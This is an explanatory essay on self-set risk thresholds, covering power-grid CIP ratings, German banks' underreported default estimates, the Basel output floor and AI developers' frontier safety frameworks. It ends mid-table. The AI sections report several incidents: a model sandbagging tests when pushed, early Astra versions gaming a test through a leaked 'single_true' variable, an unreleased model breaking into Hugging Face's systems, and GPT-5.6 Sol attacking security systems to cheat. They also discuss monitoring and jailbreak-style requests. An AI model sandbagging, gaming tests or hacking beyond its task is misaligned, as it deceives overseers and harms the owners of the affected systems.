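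NERC tested the 6,000-point line in the field before proposing it, and nobody filed a protest. The test used computer scenarios for 22 companies on both sides of the line, and none showed an effect on the grid serious enough to justify a medium rating. This is good support for lower ratings at small control centres, but weaker support for 6,000 in particular, because the companies just above the line showed no serious effect either.

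The new version will take effect in 2028 because its start date depends on that of the related standards described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Until then, auditors will keep using a revised form of the Version 5 criteria.

Those audits show that companies still have some control over whether they meet a fixed criterion, because they decide what to count. In 2025 FERC's staff advised companies to count distributed energy resources (small power sources such as solar panels and batteries) when rating their control centres, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

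The audit report of October 2026 found a larger gap, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Affiliates and outside firms were running plants for several operators from one control point. Together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had counted only its own plants and rated itself low impact. An attacker who broke into the control point could reach them all. Assante described this problem in 2009, when he asked companies to consider the whole connected grid as well as their own assets.

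Some owners of new solar, wind and battery plants had not applied the criteria at all. They had misunderstood when commercial operation begins, and one operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. Shared control remains among NERC's priorities for monitoring companies in 2027, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

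## When banks measured their own risk, and the floor that followed

Power plant owners can influence how they fare under a fixed criterion by choosing what to count. Large banks have had more influence over a fixed limit, because regulators let them estimate the risk it applies to. The regulator decides how much capital a bank needs for a given amount of risk, but the bank can reduce the capital it needs by lowering its risk estimate.

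### From a loan to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is its own money, rather than money it has borrowed from depositors and others. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) gives the example of a bank that borrows $100 from one person and lends it to another. If the second person does not repay, the bank cannot repay the first and fails. If the bank had instead lent $8 of its own money and $92 of borrowed money, it could lose $8 and still repay everyone. Banks prefer to hold less capital than society would want, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues shift some of the losses from a failure to other people. Offshore oil operators have a similar incentive to spend too little on safety.

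The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, agreed the first common capital rules in 1988. Those rules sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank could therefore replace a safe loan with a riskier one from the same group, earn more interest and hold no extra capital. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, addressed this by letting banks use internal models. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model, approved by its supervisor and used to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. For a company loan, the calculation has four steps:

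1. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
2. A formula written by the regulators converts this probability into a risk weight.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight. The total for all its assets is its risk-weighted assets.
4. The bank must hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets.

For an unsecured loan of €100 million to a company with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, the formula gives a risk weight of 65%, so the bank needs about €5.2 million of capital. If the correct probability is 0.54%, the risk weight should be 76% and the capital €6.1 million. Under the standardised approach, which other banks continued to use, the risk weight for most company loans was 100% and the capital €8 million. The regulators controlled the formula and the 8%, but a lower estimate of default probability still reduced the capital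 a bank needed.

Supervisors restricted the estimates banks could use. A German bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it for capital purposes, and it had to validate the model every year. Loan officers could override the model's output, but the supervisor might demand a revision if they did so too often. This is much closer oversight than a defence contractor receives when it sets a parameter that a NIST standard leaves open.

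### What the German loan records showed

In their *Journal of Finance* article *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compared the banks' risk estimates with what happened to the loans. They concluded that banks "systematically underreported risk", and did so more when they had more to gain. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) describe the data and tests in detail.

The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted internal models, but they made about half of the loans. They had to move their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, because the supervisor approved each model separately and some models had to wait for more data. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans on internal models and others still on the standardised approach. It estimated default probabilities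 for both, but only the estimates for loans on internal models affected its capital.

The table gives averages for these 45 banks between 2008 and 2012.

| | Loans on internal models | Loans still on the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks rated the loans under internal models as safer than those still under the standardised approach, yet the loans under internal models defaulted more often. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), an earlier working paper, found that the banks underpredicted default rates for these loans by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The recession explains little of this gap, because actual defaults exceeded the estimates in all five years, including the recovery. For the loans still under the standardised approach, the estimates were about right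 in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

These averages could still mislead if the two groups of loans went to different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks, only one of which had moved its loan to an internal model. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, since a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of a company's loans. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. The result held when they also allowed for differences between banks in each year.

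Banks did not move their portfolios in random order, which is a possible weakness. But they had to start with the models that had the most data and the best record, and those should have produced smaller errors.

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. Based on those rates, the 8% requirement was effectively about 4.5%. This is a rough calculation based on five unusual years, but it shows how far the effective requirement can move while the official one stays the same.

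### More underreporting where it paid more

Under the regulators' formula, required capital rises most steeply with the estimated probability of default for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves more capital than the same reduction in a high one. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans assessed with internal models into four equal groups by estimated probability of default.

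| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The group with the lowest estimates accounted for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion shortfall. Random error would produce part of this pattern, since the loans with the lowest estimates will include many that a bank underestimated by chance. But random error should also make the highest estimates too high on average, and those were also too low.

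Two other comparisons fit the same explanation. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates of default probability for the same company in the same year than better capitalised banks did, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The larger banks in the group underreported default probabilities less, possibly because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements. Under an advanced version of the system, banks also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Loans under that version had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the basic version, which suggests that giving banks more to estimate made the problem worse.

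The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing customers, which a supervisor could have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have omitted unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, from their estimates. Banks underreported risk less for companies with a public credit rating, which the supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the companies had a rating, so this evidence is weak, but it is consistent with banks being more careful where errors were easier to find.

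### Innocent explanations and a point in the models' favour

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several less damning explanations, including the winner's curse. Suppose a company's true default probability is 1%, and three banks honestly estimate 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan and wins the customer, so the register shows 0.8%. The recorded estimates would be too low on average even though no bank was biased. This would also explain why the errors were concentrated in new loans.

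The interest rates are the main evidence against this explanation. A bank that believed its low estimate should have charged less, but banks charged higher rates on the loans they reported as safer, even for the same company in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. However, the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and had to infer them from repayments and companies' accounts. The evidence that the estimates were too low is therefore stronger than the evidence that the banks knew it.

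Banks using the advanced version, which gave them more freedom, had a wider gap between risk weights and losses. This counts against another possibility, that the supervisor's restrictions on changing approved models prevented banks from correcting their errors.

The internal models' one clear advantage was that they better separated the borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate or overestimate their risk. If it assigns default probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 2% to borrowers whose true probabilities are twice as high, it ranks them correctly but halves the bank's apparent risk. A regulator could keep the ranking and correct the probabilities, which would preserve much of what made internal models attractive.

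The reform also led banks to lend more to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% compared with those that did not. Behn and colleagues did not try to assess whether the benefits of this lending outweighed the drawback of having less capital to absorb losses. Only the largest banks could afford the new system, so it helped them gain business from smaller competitors.

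### Trading risk, where errors show up sooner

Banks also use internal models to estimate the risk of losses on shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The supervisor can check these estimates more quickly, by comparing them with the bank's actual trading losses. If losses exceed the estimates too often, the supervisor raises the capital requirement by up to a third and may require the bank to revise the model.

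That penalty can be too small to deter underreporting. In simplified form, the rules Sizova describes require capital of three to four times the reported risk, depending on the model's record. A bank that correctly reports a risk of 100 needs 300 in capital. If it reports 60 and receives the maximum penalty, it needs only 240. A bank that underreports by more than 25% saves capital even at the maximum penalty, unless the supervisor makes it change its model.

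Sizova collected reports of model changes at 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019. Banks that had underreported their risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital requirement. After US regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, underreporting rose by 50% and reported risk fell by 35%. Sizova also cites a study by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), which found that banks with larger trading operations underreported more, and that banks tended to underreport when they were close to the threshold for penalties.

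The sample is small and depends partly on what banks chose to disclose, so it is weaker evidence than the German comparison of loans to the same company. It still suggests that frequent feedback is not enough if the penalty for an error is smaller than the gain from it. Sizova's analysis indicates that better supervision can reduce the problem.

### How the output floor works

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed a package of changes that kept internal models but restricted them. It set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates, gave more detailed instructions on how to produce them, and introduced an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised approach:

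risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal figure) and (0.725 × standardised figure).

CEPS (2026), a European policy institute, explains that the floor was a response to repeated Basel Committee findings that risk-weighted assets varied between banks by more than real differences in their loans could explain. This variation made the banks' capital ratios hard to compare.

If the standardised approach gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 80, the floor is 58. The table shows the effect on three banks with different internal figures.

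| Internal figure | Figure that counts | Capital at 8% without the floor | Capital at 8% with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | 3.20 | 4.64 |
| 60 | 60 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 75 | 75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The first bank needs 45% more capital than before, though still less than the 6.40 it would need under the standardised approach. It has no reason to reduce its estimates further, because an internal figure of 30 would result in the same requirement.

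The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate but does not make the estimate correct. If the true figure for the second bank is 75, the bank is underreporting its risk by a fifth and the floor has no effect. A bank can still use its model to lower its requirement by up to 27.5% from the standardised level, whether its low figure reflects safe loans or optimistic estimates.

### Objections to the floor and its expected effects

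The main objection to a floor is that it makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, when internal models were meant to make them more sensitive. Once the floor determines a bank's requirement, another €100 loan to a company with a standardised weight of 100% adds €5.80 to the bank's required capital, however safe the company is. An internal model might have required only €1.90 for a very safe borrower. The bank then has a reason to prefer riskier companies that pay more interest, as banks did under the 1988 rules.

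This matters less if the low estimates are wrong. In the German data, the safest-looking quarter of loans would have needed €6.10 of capital per €100 at actual default rates, slightly more than the floor's €5.80, so on average the floor would not have required too much capital for these loans. It would still require too much from a bank whose low estimates are accurate. Regulators could reduce this problem by making the standardised approach distinguish better between borrowers, since the floor would then vary with risk too.

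The floor also affects only some banks. Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* indicate that it would determine the requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. *Basel III output floor set to bind 25% of large banks* gives a similar share for large international banks, and *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* gives a higher estimate for Europe.

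These forecasts show how many banks would need to use the floor, but not whether it would make banks' risk estimates more accurate or their failures rarer. A useful study would follow banks on both sides of the floor as it takes effect and compare their estimates for the same borrowers. If banks stop understating risk once they gain nothing from it, estimates from banks already at the floor should become more accurate than those from banks still above it.

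### The EU, the UK and the United States in late 2026

The EU's floor started at 50% in January 2025 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some kinds of lending. The UK scheduled its floor to start in January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030. European banks have called for a weaker floor, but CEPS opposes weakening it.

Current US rules instead make the largest banks calculate their requirements with both internal models and a standardised approach, and comply with the stricter result. A low internal estimate therefore cannot take a bank below the standardised requirement. In March 2026 regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with one. According to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies involved, this would remove the model-based approaches to credit risk (the risk that borrowers default) and operational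 risk (the risk of losses from events such as fraud or system failures). Banks could still use models for trading risk.

Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the US proposal would not apply the 72.5% floor to the remaining models. *Risk.net*'s *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that US regulators have abandoned floors they "fought hard to include" in the international agreement. Michael Barr, a former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, criticised the departures from the Basel standard, while the current vice chair, Michelle Bowman, rejected "blind adherence" to it. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* warns that other countries may respond by relaxing their own rules.

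CEPS replies that the US plan is not a precedent for a weaker floor in Europe, because the plan removes most of the models that the floor is meant to restrain. This argument is convincing for loans, because a regulator that calculates credit risk with standard weights does not need a floor under the banks' own calculations. It is less convincing for trading, where the models would remain and where Sizova found that penalties do too little to discourage underreporting.

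The US proposal would also leave banks some influence over how risky their loans are rated. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) explains that a company loan would qualify for a favourable 65% risk weight if the bank's own rating system classed the borrower as "investment grade", meaning fairly unlikely to default. The 2023 version of the proposal had reserved this weight for certain publicly listed companies, and pension funds and others objected. Under the new version, the bank would have to use the same ratings in its own business decisions and have the system independently validated every year, including against outside information. A bank that is optimistic about a borrower could lower the risk weight to 65% but no further. Banks would have the strongest incentive to be optimistic about borrowers just below investment grade.

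The US rule was not yet final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish it shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Why the supervisors missed the errors

German supervisors had approved the models and had good reason to want accurate estimates. But they examined hundreds of models one at a time, and safe borrowers rarely default. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans with an estimated default probability of 0.38% and a true probability of 0.54%. The bank's estimate implies 3.8 defaults a year, while the true probability implies 5.4. If defaults are independent, the bank still has a 37% chance of four or fewer in a year, which would look consistent with its estimate. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they pooled loans from 45 banks over five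 years and compared estimates for the same companies. They also had interest rate data, which the supervisors did not collect.

If a measurement is 30% too low, a limit of 100 allows an actual value of about 143. A fixed limit constrains little when the regulated party controls the measurement and errors are hard to detect, and the same is true for AI developers that run their own safety evaluations. A regulator can respond by taking over the measurement, as the United States has proposed for bank loans, or by limiting how far a favourable measurement can lower the requirement, as the output floor does for bank capital. It can also have several parties measure the same thing independently, which is how the errors in the German estimates were found.

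## How AI developers define dangerous capability and test for it

Under a voluntary frontier safety framework, the AI developer decides both how to measure risk and what to do about the result. German banks also estimated their own risk, but regulators wrote the formula that turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to set their own thresholds for severe risk. According to a UK government press release, their frameworks would explain when such a risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. In the most extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Four more companies have since joined, according to METR.

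The commitments specify a consequence but leave the level of risk open. Companies would take advice on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Norway's 1991 offshore regulation likewise required companies to write limits without specifying how strict they should be. Most Norwegian operators set a numerical limit on expected deaths. AI developers lack the accident records to calculate expected deaths, so they usually set capability thresholds instead.

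### From a threat to a safeguard

Seven steps lead from imagining an attack to deciding what to do with a real model. The table applies them to an invented example, with responsibilities divided as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | Example | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A small gang uses a model to break into hundreds of hospitals | Staff write it; the Safety Advisory Group approves it |
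| Capability threshold | The model can carry out such attacks without an expert's help | Staff write it; the group approves it with the scenario |
| Proxy test | The model attacks copies of real software in a laboratory | Staff build or choose the test |
| Alert level | A test score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold | Staff, in advance |
| Expert judgement | Specialists study the scores and other evidence | The group recommends a classification |
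| Safeguards | The model refuses harmful requests, and OpenAI monitors its use | Staff propose them; the group assesses them |
| Residual risk | The gang may still succeed | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to describe a threat scenario in detail, including the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques the attacker uses, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. The developer can then look for the stages where the attacker would need a model's help. For example, a gang that knows how to extort money but cannot find new software flaws would need a model to find them, so the threshold should include that ability.

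The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Top management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts can contribute at several steps, but OpenAI chooses when to involve them. It uses independent testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Under the framework, no outsider can veto a classification or a release.

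Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes a similar process. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to get a warning before a model reaches them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google's response may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if a test turns out to be easier than Google expected, but it also lets Google change a threshold after a model has reached it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

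The last step leaves the most room for judgement. To decide whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often related incidents have happened and what other public models can do. If rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google judges that its own release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own release while the total risk rises. The Norwegian oil industry's example criterion, which compares an operator's risk with the level already established in the industry, has the same weakness.

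### How the frameworks word the danger of cyberattacks

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Both thresholds refer to "hardened" systems, which their owners have made difficult to break into.

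| Threshold | What the model can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | How much protection is reasonable, and which flaws are relevant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, produce zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems, how hardened, and how new the attack must be |
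| Google, critical capability level | Have the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by helping with a cyberattack | How much help, and how much harm is severe |

How a developer interprets "reasonably hardened" can make a large difference to the result. The organisations that Bitsight scanned typically took months to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, while US federal agencies normally had two weeks to fix recent ones. A model might be able to break into most companies like those Bitsight scanned but few federal agencies. In that case, whether it has reached High depends on which group the developer's test resembles.

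Google's wording for other dangers has similar gaps. METR quotes the 2025 version's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model crosses if its help to attackers with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two analysts who agree on everything the model can do could still disagree about whether it has crossed this threshold, if one counts 100 deaths as severe and the other requires 10,000.

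Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as severe under the second document but not the first.

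The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research do not depend on skill at cyberattacks. That skill could still matter for the sabotage threshold, which concerns AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and acting on their own. For each of these dangers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to judge.

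One of NIST's standards marks each open parameter with a blank that the organisation has to fill in. An open parameter in an AI developer's threshold is harder to find, because the developer can adopt "reasonably hardened" as its threshold without ever writing down a value. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility across different models and contexts". NIST gives much the same reason for its blanks.

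### Numbers that developers set for themselves

Some developers use numerical thresholds. METR finds that the policies of xAI and Magic rely on scores in standard tests more than most others do. However, xAI said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, so it did not clearly commit to using them. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also partly numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

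Under OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This threshold is qualitative, but the four tests OpenAI uses have numerical alert levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, explains how the company chose those levels.

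| Test | Alert level | Basis for the alert level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virus experiments | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge usually gained by hands-on work | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63% | 90% |
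| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide what a model knows. On the third test, Astra is above the alert level only if refusals count as right answers. OpenAI counts them that way, which is the more cautious method. A developer that counted refusals as wrong answers could report that the model had stayed below the same alert level.

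The threshold levels are also less exact than they look. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one scientist could move it. There is also no particular reason for danger to begin where a model does better than four-fifths of experts at correcting protocols. Similarly, the 500-kilovolt threshold for the power grid was easy to apply but only loosely related to a substation's importance. Numbers are still more useful than adjectives because outsiders can see and dispute them.

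OpenAI says it was difficult to set alert levels for its three newest tests for the Critical level in biology. It relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls the results preliminary. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function. The alert level is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. A moderate error in the alert level would not have changed that result, but it could determine whether the next model reaches the alert level.

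### Two surveys of the frameworks

All twelve published policies in METR's December 2025 comparison described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the protection of model weights. Nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven said the company would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, although a test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look harmless.

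METR counted an element as present regardless of how strong it was. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, went further and scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated the score a company would get by adopting the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion.

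| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Thresholds belong to the second area, where companies could learn least from one another. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had identified yet. Plans for controlling an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes were mostly research directions. Governance had the largest gap between the median and the best practice. For example, seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades.

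The researchers note that their scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. On risk tolerance, the company in the earlier illustration that wrote a limit of 150 while operating at 100 would therefore get credit for stating a clear number, although the number changes nothing. The study points out that stating a limit also lets outsiders see if the company later weakens it. Google and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks since the study, so its scores describe the field as it was in late 2025.

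### Why a test rarely settles the matter

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy in February 2026, it reported that it could neither rule out nor show that its models had crossed its biology threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A model that cannot correct a simple laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a weapon, so a low score on this kind of proxy test is reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, because the beginner would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

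Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its test has an alert level that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would reach. If the model stays below the alert level, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2%. If the model reaches it, the chance rises only to 37%, which is too high to ignore but doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. As models improve in general, more of the harmless ones reach the alert level. Once 90% of them do, reaching it raises the chance only from 20% to 21%.

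OpenAI has already retired the tests it used for the High cyber threshold because models had become too good at them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests in the table above. The alternative is to study whether beginners do real laboratory work better with a model than without one. OpenAI describes such studies as resource-intensive and uses them only as occasional checks, because it releases new models too often to rely on them. It says more of these studies could still change its view of whether Astra has reached High in biology.

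Low scores can understate what a model can do, since an attacker may have more time or better tools than the testers. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound. A model that detects signs of a test can also lower its own scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A variable on the test computer had "single_true" in its name, and some early versions of Astra used this to infer that only one protein would bind.

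Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer's default assumption matters a great deal. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This resembles the "rule out" approach that Assante recommended to power companies, which treats an asset as critical until the company has shown otherwise. The approach protects against tests that miss a danger. However, if no available test can clear a capable model, every new model will count as above the threshold. The threshold will then no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and the outcome will depend on the judgement about safeguards.

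### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI had to apply this approach to its Critical cyber threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, based on preliminary tests and experts' assessments. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills.

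For Critical models, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not contain such a standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework.

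OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began using software tools to monitor all use of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, prompted largely by the Hugging Face break-in. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

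Work that met the new requirements continued. This complied with the rule only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. Only OpenAI could decide whether they did, because it had written the rule, left the standard blank and then filled it in within days of needing it. The rule still seems to have had some effect, since the company accepted delays and extra costs, although the Hugging Face break-in would probably have led to some of the same measures without the rule.

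On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI gave this little weight because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

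The strongest evidence came from trials on widely used software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

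Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, produced more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

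Whether this evidence meets the definition depends on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted. OpenAI's own trials covered a browser and an operating system, which is arguably not "many" systems. Its experts considered both targets hardened, while Irregular used "fully hardened" only for targets that Astra did not defeat. A developer wanting to avoid the Critical classification could have used Irregular's results to argue for High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, unlike the German banks, whose estimates were too low where a low estimate saved them capital. This is a point in favour of letting developers judge their own models, but it is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny after the break-in.

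On 1 September OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra two days later despite the Critical classification. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's evidence included a test using requests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, may stop some of the requests that Astra does not refuse. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses how effective each safeguard must be, so an outsider cannot use the framework to tell whether 91.5% is enough.

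OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the model very difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

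## How AI developers have applied and changed their own thresholds

An AI developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes in each version, usually with reasons, so outsiders can see how a rule changed after the company began to apply it.

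### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against the theft of model weights and against misuse, mainly for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

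The table shows the main changes up to 2025, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "Looser" means the new text allows something the old text did not, and "tighter" means the reverse. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
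|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Teams were putting frequency before quality | Looser |
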